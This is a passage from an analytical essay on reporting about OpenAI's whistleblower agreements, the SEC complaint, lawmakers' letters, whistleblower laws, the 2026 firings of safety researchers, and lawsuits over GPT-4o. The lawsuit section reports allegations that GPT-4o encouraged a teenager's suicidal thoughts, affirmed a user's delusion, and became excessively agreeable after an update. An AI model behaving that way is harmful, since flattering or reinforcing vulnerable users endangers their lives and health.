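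The headline therefore goes well beyond the rule. "Airing" suggests speaking in public, and "safety risks" need not involve any crime or fraud. The story's opening sentence is closer because it refers to warning regulators, but it still says the warnings are about "grave risks" to humanity. Further down, the reporters accurately describe the missing exemption as one for "disclosing securities violations to the SEC". They did not invent the broader version, since KKC's own press release claimed that the contracts blocked employees from raising "legitimate concerns about AI safety" with federal regulators. The contracts may well have had that effect in practice, because an employee who reads a blanket ban is unlikely to work out which parts of it are void. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) was more careful and described the issue as communication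 with the SEC about securities law violations.

### OpenAI's reply and the matter of old contracts

OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong told The Washington Post that "our whistleblower policy protects employees' rights to make protected disclosures". She added that the company believed rigorous debate about the technology was essential and had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process.

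Wong's statement covers at most one of the four alleged violations, because removing non-disparagement terms does not address the alleged terms on prior consent, secrecy or waived awards. The whistleblower policy might help with those, but a contract can contradict it, and a nervous employee will probably obey whichever carries the penalty. Wong did not deny in the published statement that the agreements had contained the terms Kohn described.

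Kohn wrote mostly about OpenAI's "prior" NDAs and acknowledged that the company was apparently making changes. Law360 could not tell whether the agreements were still in force. Kohn argued that the SEC should punish OpenAI even if it was already replacing the contracts, because KBR had paid a penalty despite agreeing to correct its wording, and because OpenAI had used its agreements widely and for a long time. People who had signed the old versions also needed to hear that they were free to report.

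The SEC has since given him a better precedent in *In re Foot Locker* (2026). The agency found that the shoe retailer had violated the rule by making departing employees give up whistleblower awards in return for severance pay. The SEC knew of no case in which Foot Locker had enforced the term or the term had kept anyone from coming forward, and the company had begun phasing it out in March 2024, before the agency contacted it. Foot Locker still agreed to a $148,000 penalty, without admitting or denying the findings, according to Troutman's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026).

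That order seems to defeat the "prior agreements" objection as a matter of SEC practice. It also weakens any defence based on Altman's assurance that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity, because under the SEC's reading, a company breaks the rule by putting the term in front of employees.

### Ordinary drafting or a plan to silence staff

Other readers accepted that the terms were probably illegal but doubted that this meant very much. In *OpenAI Might Have Lucrative NDAs*, a Bloomberg finance column, Levine (2024) repeated an old joke about the easiest lucrative job in finance. You join a hedge fund and sign a promise not to disclose its secrets "unless required by law". Then you send the promise to the SEC, which fines the fund $10 million and gives you $3 million. The law does not *require* anyone to volunteer a tip, so a promise with only that exception still forbids voluntary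 disclosures. The joke is barely an exaggeration, since in 2023 the SEC fined the hedge fund D.E. Shaw $10 million for confidentiality terms without an exception for SEC whistleblowers, according to Legal Dive.

Commenters on an online forum about AI risk took a similar view of OpenAI. One suggested that the company had thought of itself as a Silicon Valley firm and used a Silicon Valley NDA, without consulting the sort of lawyers a finance company would have hired. Another leaned, with little confidence, towards thinking that the complainants were opportunists hoping for a cut of a standard settlement, and wished that the contracts were public.

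The precedents support the view that such terms are common. If a shoe retailer and a small energy company both made departing staff waive whistleblower awards, OpenAI's waiver is more likely to have come from a lawyer's template than from an attempt to hide the dangers of AI. Kohn's allegations are therefore weak evidence that OpenAI's leaders meant to withhold information from regulators. The threat to employees' equity is better evidence that they meant to keep people quiet, but it came from Vox's report and concerned criticism in general.

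None of this is much of a defence to the charge. The rule forbids "any action to impede" and makes no exception for clauses that a company copied without thinking. Carelessly drafted clauses can also be effective at discouraging people, who see only the words and the penalty. Former OpenAI researcher William Saunders told Business Insider (*Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC*, 2024) that the NDAs and the firing of his colleague Leopold Aschenbrenner had led to the four demands in the June open letter. That is some evidence that staff took their agreements seriously, though he was not describing anyone who had abandoned a report to the SEC.

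The fact that these penalties are routine does not show that they work. Chris Baker, a San Francisco lawyer who won a $27 million settlement for Google employees over confidentiality agreements, told the Post that for employers "the cost of leaks is sometimes way greater than the cost of litigation". Penalties like Foot Locker's or Monolith's would be trivial for a company of OpenAI's size, though an order to write to every former employee might trouble it more.

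### The "criminal prosecutions" claim

Kohn told the Post that the agreements threatened employees with criminal prosecution under trade secret laws if they reported violations of law to federal authorities. This is the most alarming allegation in the story and the least supported. If true, it would be much worse than a missing exemption. One forum commenter at first thought it crossed a line that OpenAI had not crossed before, but decided after discussion that it was "probably exaggerated".

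The claim is not among the letter's four allegations. Kohn did bring up criminal law in the letter, but the people at risk of prosecution would be those who retaliated against informants, not the informants. He asked the SEC to check for breaches of a federal obstruction statute that punishes such retaliation with up to ten years in prison. His public statement says only that the agreements "potentially" violated obstruction laws, while it calls the Dodd-Frank violations "clear".

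There may be an innocent way to reconcile the two. Stealing trade secrets can be a federal crime, and employment contracts sometimes warn of this. If OpenAI's contracts included that warning without mentioning the legal protection for people who report to the government, a whistleblowers' lawyer might well call it a threat of prosecution. Kohn also told the Post that the agreements threatened "severe sanctions" without recognising the right to report, which fits this explanation. But the explanation is a guess, and without the text of the contracts the claim should carry little weight.

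### The status of the complaint

Kohn said in July 2024 that the SEC had responded to the complaint. The response could have been anything from an acknowledgement to a call from an investigator, and the Post could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation. An SEC representative told Business Insider that the agency would neither confirm nor deny receiving a complaint.

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of an outcome or of any SEC action against OpenAI over its agreements. The agency still enforces the rule, but apparently less often. It brought many such cases under Gensler, but Foot Locker's was the first under his successor, Paul Atkins, according to Regulatory Oversight's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026). The SEC (2026) counted 348 enforcement actions of all kinds in the year to September and stressed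 fraud, market manipulation and insider trading, which may mean fewer cases about the wording of contracts.

The SEC may have closed the matter without telling the public, or its staff may still be working on it. A long silence is not unusual and does not mean the complaint failed. The Foot Locker order came more than two years after the company began to drop the offending term.

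## What senators, OpenAI, lawmakers and plaintiffs did with the reporting

### Letters to Sam Altman

On 22 July 2024, nine days after the SEC story, five senators led by Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, sent Altman twelve questions. The senators cited both Post stories, along with reporting by Vox, Fortune and The New York Times, but took little detail from them. They used the 12 July story mainly to ask whether OpenAI let independent experts test its systems before release. They also asked whether government agencies could test its next major model, and whether the company would keep its promise to devote 20% of its computing power to safety research.

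Besides asking about cancelled equity, the senators asked OpenAI to give up any power to exclude its critics from the private share sales it arranged. Employees could usually sell their shares only in those sales, so a critic who was excluded might keep the equity but be unable to sell it.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July, two weeks before the deadline. NDTV (2024) reported that he pledged not to enforce non-disparagement agreements against current or former employees, except where the agreement was mutual, meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Mutual agreements are common when a company and an employee settle a dispute, and people who leave after a dispute are among the most likely to have something critical to say.

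Kwon wrote that staff could report to any government agency, and that since March 2024 they had been able to raise safety concerns anonymously through a hotline called the Integrity Line. OpenAI later said the hotline began in April. If either date is right, it was already running when employees complained about the GPT-4o tests. People with knowledge of the tests still went to a newspaper. They may have tried the hotline first, not known about it, or not trusted it.

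He also repeated the 20% promise, to be met "over multiple years". The next day, Altman said the share was for "safety efforts across the entire company". But Fortune had described the original pledge as computing power for work on the most dangerous kind of AI. Altman's version is much easier to keep, because ordinary work such as filtering harmful requests could count towards it. A total spread over several years is also nearly impossible for an outsider to check.

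In a narrower letter of 1 August, Chuck Grassley asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, requested copies of the new agreements, and asked how many SEC investigations the company had faced since 2023. He also asked how many employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had allowed it. This was probably the sharpest question in any of the letters, because a list of such requests would be direct evidence that OpenAI had applied the consent requirement that the whistleblowers alleged.

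Grassley's staff had already asked OpenAI for records twice, on 19 and 29 July. His spokesperson told the Post that the company had not yet provided them, according to the article in the Press Herald.

Grassley also misread the 12 July story. He wrote that it "quoted multiple employees admitting OpenAI 'squeezed' and 'skirted' safety protocols". Both words came from one person, the anonymous representative of the Preparedness team. The representative acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed" but told the reporters, in the Sun Journal text, "I definitely don't think we skirted on [the tests]".

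The Post obtained the letter exclusively and reported on it without correcting the mistake. Its account attributed "squeezed" to the representative and left out "skirted", so its readers did not see the mistake. The Post also made its own claim stronger. In July its reporters wrote that the incident raised questions about the government's reliance on self-policing, and in August the Post wrote that the hurried tests had undermined OpenAI's pledge to the White House.

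Grassley's letter does not independently confirm either July story. His office gave the Post the whistleblowers' letter, the Post wrote about it, Grassley cited the Post, and the Post then reported that he had cited it.

Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Massachusetts Democrats, wrote to Altman on 8 August after reading Kwon's reply. Several of their questions were about what the reply had left out. They asked how many reports the Integrity Line had received, how many had reached the board and whether OpenAI had punished anyone for making one. They also asked which document governed if a contract contradicted the employee handbook Kwon had cited in OpenAI's defence.

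The lawmakers drew on the Post's reporting of William Saunders's remark about hasty safety work and of the compressed timetable for GPT-4o. They asked for a detailed account of every case in which an OpenAI product had bypassed safety protocols. They mentioned one such case, Microsoft's early use of GPT-4 in India, which they said Microsoft had first denied and then admitted. They also thought Altman's personal investments in companies that did business with OpenAI might give him a reason to release products quickly.

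OpenAI does not seem to have published an answer to Grassley or to Warren and Trahan.

### OpenAI's policy on raising concerns

In October 2024, OpenAI published its internal policy on raising concerns, and on 12 January 2026 it issued a much fuller version that answers some of the lawmakers' questions. Under it, employees are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority", such as the SEC or Congress, and need not notify the company in advance. At least on paper, this addresses the alleged requirement to get the company's consent. The policy does not mention whistleblower awards, which the old agreements allegedly made staff give up.

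In the same policy, OpenAI (2026) defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that its technology could harm customers, other people or society. The policy's examples include failure to follow the Preparedness Framework and gaps in launch processes. An employee's concern that a week was too short to test GPT-4o would now fit this definition.

OpenAI handles safety concerns differently from allegations of misconduct, which can lead to an investigation with interviews and a finding. For a safety concern, the compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can then pass the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or a board committee, or conclude that the decision was properly made. This process would not have helped much in May 2024, when the responsible leaders already knew that time was short and went ahead.

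The policy protects outside reports only when they go to public authorities. It lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks" as misconduct. OpenAI (2026) also stressed that revealing trade secrets remained prohibited, except in protected disclosures. EU law may protect staff in the European Union, but not their American colleagues, if they go public after an authority has failed to act or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public.

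The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a group that campaigns for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, had sent OpenAI detailed criticism of the 2024 version of its Raising Concerns Policy. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the group called the new version the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. The new version is real progress, but OpenAI wrote it and also decides whether someone has broken it.

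### Protection for lawful but risky conduct

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, could give employees firmer protection than a company's promise. The act, which took effect in January 2026, protects certain employees who tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager that a developer has broken it. It also protects them if they report a reasonable belief that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

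Under SB 53, an employee can report a danger even if nobody has broken a law, which Rule 21F-17(a) does not allow for. But late amendments narrowed the group of people the bill covers, Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The final text covers employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

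SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably cover a member of the Preparedness team, but not an engineer who works on ChatGPT's memory feature and notices that lonely users are becoming dependent on it. That harm is also unlikely to count as catastrophic. Even the Preparedness tester might have had trouble with a complaint about GPT-4o, because the insiders expected the model to pass and a specific and substantial danger would have been hard to claim. SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, but OpenAI's framework set no minimum time for tests.

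The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act is broader. Grassley introduced it in May 2025, with Schatz among the co-sponsors. It would protect workers in any role who reported a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, whether they reported it to federal authorities, Congress or their own managers. The danger would not have to be illegal or catastrophic, and a contract could not waive the protection. The engineer worried about dependent users would have a much better case under this bill. Someone who thought only that a test was rushed might still have no case, because a rushed test is not in itself a substantial and specific danger.

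The bill was still a proposal in August 2026, when *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) urged lawmakers to expand it and similar plans. There is no sign that Congress has passed it since. The paper also pointed to a problem that wider coverage does not solve, which is that outsiders can rarely tell whose account of a disputed dismissal is true. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company cited sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denied. SB 53 helps a little, because once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

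California's protection may not last. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan and the California Republican Jay Obernolte have drafted a bill that would override state AI laws for three years. A Senate draft would also override them and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (September 2026). If either passed without an exception for whistleblowers, employees could lose the state protection before they gained a federal one.

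### The dismissals of October 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The dispute was partly about METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate that summer's breach at Hugging Face. METR published a detailed report on it in late August.

In *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Chan (2026) reported both sides' accounts for the Associated Press. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, without giving more details, and that talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter, the three said that Balesni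 had carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

Even if the researchers are right about what happened, they would have trouble finding a law that protected what they told METR, because METR is neither a government body nor part of OpenAI. SB 53 and the federal bill do not cover reports to a private evaluator, and Rule 21F-17(a) covers only communications with the SEC. OpenAI's policy treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct, and the dispute probably depends on what counts as unauthorised. The company had authorised Korbak to talk to METR, but a researcher in his position may share only some things, and the company decides which.

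The researchers might have a stronger case if they could show that OpenAI fired them for raising concerns inside the company. SB 53 protects internal reports of catastrophic danger and covers employees such as safety researchers. The published accounts do not make clear whether the researchers made such a report.

Neither account is easy to check. OpenAI has not said publicly which policies the three broke or what information was involved. If the policies are clear, it could presumably name them without revealing secrets. Balesni inferred the motive, and a sincere safety researcher can also mishandle confidential material. OpenAI agreed the next month to let METR examine its models from inside, which is some evidence that it was not trying to shut METR out. But a company can agree to that and still punish its staff for being too candid with an outside evaluator.

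Nolan (2026) argued in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats asked Altman at the end of October to promise to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers. The senators had also asked the company for a promise two years earlier.

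### The launch party in court

Plaintiffs also used the 12 July story in lawsuits against OpenAI. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI and Altman that August. They allege that GPT-4o encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and gave him practical help. Two complaints from June 2026 make similar claims. In *Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation*, a mother is suing over the suicide of her daughter Alice, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal. The plaintiff in *Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*, Michael Lines, has bipolar disorder and survived a suicide attempt. He alleges that GPT-4o confirmed his delusion that he was Jesus Christ.

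All three complaints quote the anonymous insider who told the Post that OpenAI planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe, but the lawyers changed several details surrounding the quotation.

| Subject | The Post's story | The complaints |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who complained about the party | One of three anonymous people familiar with the matter | An OpenAI "employee" who "revealed" it (Raine, Lines) or "admitted" it (Carrier) |
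| How long the tests should have taken | No figure | "Months" (all three) |
| Altman's part | Company leaders set the date. The representative said top executives fully supported his team | Altman "personally overruled" safety staff who wanted more time (all three) |

The plaintiffs' most important addition to the reporting was the claim that OpenAI had planned months of safety testing. In *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), their lawyers wrote that OpenAI had compressed "months of planned safety evaluation into just one week, according to reports". The Post reported the single week, and Fortune (2024) later reported nine days, but neither reported that OpenAI had planned to spend months. By June 2026, the lawyers in the Carrier case had dropped "according to reports" and stated the claim as fact.

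The claim could still be true. The Raines allege that OpenAI had meant to release GPT-4o later in 2024, and that Altman moved the launch up to 13 May to get ahead of a Google event the next day. If so, the original plan may well have allowed more time for tests. Lines's lawyers instead point to the more than six months that OpenAI reportedly spent testing GPT-4, but that doesn't show what the company had planned for GPT-4o. Outside testers had worked with early versions of GPT-4o from March, so in one sense OpenAI did spend months on it too.

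Lawyers from the same organisation, Tech Justice Law, worked on all three complaints, and the wording is often nearly identical, so the complaints do not amount to three separate confirmations.

Lines's lawyers also quote a tester who called the shortened testing "reckless". They apply the quote to GPT-4o, but it comes from the Financial Times's April 2025 report on OpenAI's testing at that time, so the tester was probably talking about a later model. The lawyers also cite the 13 July story as evidence of a pattern of bypassing safety review, although that story was about contracts.

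An even bigger problem for the plaintiffs is that the Post's story was about tests for catastrophic risk, not tests of how the model would treat a suicidal teenager over several months of conversation.

The Raines have better evidence on this point. Their lawyers cite OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, a later model, as indicating that the company originally used single questions to test how GPT-4o handled self-harm. The model got a perfect score on requests for self-harm instructions, but did worse when OpenAI tested it in longer conversations, which are much closer to how Adam used it. If that is right, the main fault was in the test's design, and a team with plenty of time could have made the same mistake.

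OpenAI also kept changing GPT-4o after its launch. The lawyers in the Carrier complaint write that ChatGPT answered Alice appropriately throughout 2024, until later updates changed its behaviour. They emphasize an April 2025 update that made the model excessively agreeable, which OpenAI withdrew within about a week. This makes the May 2024 tests a fairly remote cause of her death a year later.

The story may still help the plaintiffs show what OpenAI's leaders cared about. A jury deciding whether the company was careless could reasonably want to know that it treated a launch date as fixed. But a newspaper's quotation from an unnamed insider is hearsay, which courts generally do not accept as proof that the statement is true. The plaintiffs would need the insider, or someone else who was there, to testify.

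OpenAI denies it is to blame for Adam Raine's death. In a November 2025 court filing, it argued that he had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms, which required minors to have a parent's consent. It said he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using the chatbot, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. His parents' lawyers accept that ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources, but call them "perfunctory" and say it then continued the conversation. OpenAI had already responded to the accusation that it had rushed, telling the Post that it "didn't cut corners".

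None of the three cases appears to have reached a verdict by early December 2026. The plaintiffs can demand OpenAI's internal records in the litigation, including any original schedule for testing GPT-4o, which would show whether the company ever planned to spend months testing the model.
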